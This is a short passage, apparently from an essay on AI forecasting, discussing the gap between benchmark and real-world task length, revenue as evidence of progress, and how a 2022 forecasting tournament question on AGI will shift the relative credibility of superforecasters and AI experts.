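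A 33-fold gap need not delay AGI for long. It is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, performance on real work is only about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected from June to October. If that continues, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still give an AGI date that is far too early. However, five months of records from one company are not enough to establish such a trend.

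Revenue, by contrast, suggests that AI was improving at more than tests, since companies and individuals were paying for it at a rate that surprised even enthusiasts. But customers will pay for a tool that saves them an hour a day long before it can do the whole job.

Some late forecasts for AGI did depend on the predictions that failed. Anyone who thought in 2022 that AGI was far off because neural networks would take decades to learn serious mathematics no longer has that reason and should now expect it sooner. The published medians don't show how many people reasoned this way.

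The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%. As with the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, a yes would be much stronger evidence than a no. It would multiply the experts' credibility relative to the superforecasters by nine, while a no would raise the superforecasters' relative credibility by less than a tenth.
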